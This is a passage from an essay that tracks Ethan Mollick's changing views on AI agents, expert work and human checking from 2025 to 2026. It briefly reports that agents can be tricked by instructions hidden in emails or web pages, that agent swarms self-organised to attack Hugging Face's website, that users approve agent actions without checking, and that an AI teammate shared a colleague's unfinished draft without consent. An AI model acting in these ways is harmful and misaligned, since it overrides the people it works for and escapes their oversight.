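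Mollick did not say when experts would shift to directing and checking AI, and he named no firm where the shift had begun. By late 2026 he thought AI had taken over much of the directing, which he had not expected. The checking still required people, though AI had started to do some of it too.

### From a research tool to a general agent

Mollick's advice to readers also changed after deep research became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Willison (2026) observed that Mollick's mid-2025 guide was all about chatting with a model, with Deep Research as a useful alternative mode. The July 2026 guide was mostly about general-purpose agents.

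Research was only one step in such an agent's work in an example Mollick gave in One Useful Thing that July. He told both ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's AI, to connect to his Gmail, help him prepare for an MBA seminar and answer any outstanding messages about it. About ten minutes later, each had worked out the date, done web research, made teaching materials and written an email to a colleague. Mollick thought this would have taken a person a couple of hours.

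Claude left the email as a draft, but ChatGPT sent it, because Mollick had already given it permission to send email for him. Users of the 2025 research tools could check a report before acting on it, but users of a general agent also have to decide in advance which actions need approval. Mollick recommended requiring approval for anything that sends, spends or deletes, partly because strangers can trick an agent by putting instructions in an email or on a web page. A commenter on the guide objected that people get used to these requests and click "allow" automatically. The commenter had no data, but if this is common, many experts who appear to be validating an agent's work are approving it without checking.

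### Who organises the agents

Mollick's view of the human role changed several times. In a November 2025 passage about Google's Gemini 3, which Willison (2025) quoted, he described debating statistical methods with an agent that had built its own research environment. He thought the "human in the loop", the person who oversees an automated system, was changing from "human who fixes AI mistakes" to "human who directs AI work". Gemini 3 still needed a manager to guide and check it.

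In January 2026 Mollick published an essay called *Management as AI superpower*, but by June there was less to manage. He gave Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, a single prompt for a map of travel times. *Working with Anthropic's new model feels like being a patron* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the model used cheaper models to collect data on 2,200 flights and on rail schedules, then wrote the code and tested its own work. A patron commissions a work and someone else makes it, so the role is much smaller than a manager's.

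On 1 October, Mollick (2026) admitted in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had got "something fairly large wrong". He had thought that people would need to decide how to organise agents and delegate work to them, and that learning to do this would take as much care as building a company. Instead, the agents had learned to organise themselves. He attributed his mistake to the Bitter Lesson, computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that elaborate methods designed by people tend to lose to general learning methods with more computing power. He had considered this possibility over a year earlier in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, where he asked whether AI needed to understand organisations the way people do.

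His main evidence was OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. Thousands of agents solved it in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once. Its Codex system passed the best ideas between groups.

Mollick saw something similar on a small scale when he asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for his next post. It started three agents. When he described three teams (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers) in a few sentences, it started thirteen.

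The brainstorming example is weak, because the number of agents isn't evidence that the ideas were good. The Navier–Stokes result is much stronger, but it comes from mathematics, where people can verify a proof without following the messages that led to it. A consultancy's advice on whether to enter a market can't be verified that way. People still chose the goal in both examples, so Mollick's admission covers only part of what he had meant by orchestrating.

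Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same swarm. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argued that agents need a human in the loop to behave well, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. He wants to outlaw large swarms. His limit of ten is a guess, but Mollick would probably agree that no manager could read 2.7 million messages. Mollick also acknowledged that agents had organised themselves in the same way to attack the website of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An expert who sees only a swarm's final result might not find out how the agents got it.

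### Trials of original research

Mollick asked for a review of existing studies in his 2025 test, but for new research in his 2026 trials. In June, Mollick (2026) reported in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that Fable 5 had needed only one prompt and one piece of feedback to write the most sophisticated academic social science paper he had yet seen from an AI.

The paper *Verdicts, Not Evidence* (2026) lists Claude 5 Fable as its author and studies 9,322 people who had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. It examines how entrepreneurs learn from whether a campaign reached its goal and from how much money it raised. Its main analyses follow a pre-registration, a plan fixed before any hypothesis test, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

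The data came from Mollick's own survey of thousands of entrepreneurs, so Fable did not have to recruit respondents, and Mollick was unusually well placed to judge the paper. But he compared it with other papers by AI, which doesn't show how it would compare with human work at a good journal.

In November, Mollick (2026) asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research as part of a test of original academic work (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). In 2025 he had chosen the question himself, and choosing questions is a large part of a senior researcher's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the resulting study "actually interesting and useful", but this is a passing remark from a commentator on AI, and a specialist's review would be better evidence.

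Mollick also tried Fable 5.2 on historical research. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan with 6,000 pages of reading, and much of what people know about it is scattered among students' notes and his letters. Mollick asked Fable to make a fun and engaging recreation of the course. It made a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. It also had critic agents go over every word and fact-checking agents compare the claims with the sources.

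Mollick thought the site would have taken a person months. He checked it himself and with other advanced AIs and found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it gave confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't detect any of them on its own.

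This trial fits his forecast well, since the human mostly contributed direction and judgement. It is weaker evidence of accuracy than his 2025 test, because Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, was less likely to notice a subtle mistake about Auden than one about startups.

In the trial closest to a consultancy's work, Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable compared 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues and wrote a marketing plan.

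Mollick said he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this at the end of a semester. Fable's estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. He stopped before the launch, partly because he worried the business would take customers' money without giving them something of quality. He suspected he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week. The trial therefore shows that Fable can research and plan a business, but it did not test whether Fable can run one.

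Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He excluded most actual jobs from this definition because using a computer is only part of them. Consultants also have to interview a client's staff and persuade its managers, which none of these trials tested. Others have had limited opportunity to repeat his trials. The education writer Stephen Downes found them convincing, but said in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that he could not afford to use Fable long enough to test them.

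### Whether people do the checking

Mollick's forecast depends on checking work being faster than doing it. In his 2025 essay *Making AI Work*, he wrote that many researchers had told him checking a deep research report was much faster than writing one. He gave no timings, but a rough calculation supports him. In DeepResearch Bench, OpenAI's reports averaged about 52 citations. If each citation takes three minutes to check, a report takes about 2.6 hours. Most experts on Lee's panel thought a person would need at least 10 hours to write something comparable.

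Checking a report still takes far longer than the few minutes the tool needs to write it, so people are tempted to skip it. For example, the Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps enforce the rules for welfare payments. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee because the review contained false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

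Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem. One reference was to a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague of his. The department said the corrections did not change the review's substance or recommendations.

In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that was already old by then. The case is therefore weak evidence of how accurate deep research tools are, but it shows that a firm that sells expertise can fail to check AI's work even when a specialist would notice the errors. Clients may still need such firms, as Mollick predicted, but only if the firms' experts read the work they sign.

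AI can also do some of the checking. Before Mollick's new book came out, he gave the proofread text to an OpenAI model, which worked for 30 minutes and looked up 195 references. At three minutes each, a person would have needed almost ten hours. He found all its notes accurate but rejected many as too nitpicky. This shows that the model raised few false alarms, but not how many errors it missed, which matters more to an author relying on it.

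By October, Mollick found that his personal agents were increasingly catching his mistakes, rather than the other way round. One noticed that he had put the wrong project number in an email to his town about a permit, and drafted a correction. Agents seem good at catching errors like this, where the right answer is on record. On the Auden site, though, Fable's own critics went over every word, and Mollick still had to point out that the course was dull.

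### Experts inside organisations

Mollick's trials show what one professor can do with an agent, but most experts work in organisations. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, published on 30 November, Mollick (2026) described what he had been hearing from executives at companies that had adopted AI aggressively, including a European consultancy. Almost every company, he wrote, had a few teams of two or three people who had become 10 to 100 times more productive than a year before. These teams were quickly finishing projects that dozens of people had spent months on.

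If these accounts are right, they are the best support for his claim that agents can do the work of whole teams of experts, with a few people left to direct them. But they are executives' stories, and he gives no measurements. The productive teams were also a small part of each company. These teams caused political fights and uncertainty about how to coordinate work and train everyone else.

Mollick blamed much of this on AI being a "single-player" technology, in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. If 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI, he argued, the company just has 10,000 private accounts. His own team tried Claude as a shared assistant in its Slack channels. It followed everyone's instructions and produced a lot of material, and nobody knew what its role was.

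He also described a study in which Google researchers put an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work but often bothered senior people with minor problems. After a colleague asked in passing about progress on a poster, the agent shared the unfinished draft with the team before its owner was ready. Directing AI is harder in a group because somebody has to decide whose instructions it should follow and what it may share.

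Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion from a more sceptical position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

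Mollick's trials mostly fit this distinction. Fable's facts about Auden held up when he checked them, but he faulted its taste. The business plan was plausible, but nobody knows whether it would have made money. The main exception is the original research, which was open-ended and still impressed him.

The two sides differ more over how long organisations will remain the obstacle. Mollick had already been wrong once about how much human organising AI would need, and AI systems might learn the unwritten rules of an office. But a team's reaction to a badly timed message is much harder to grade than a proof, so Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have some reason to expect slower progress in learning those rules.
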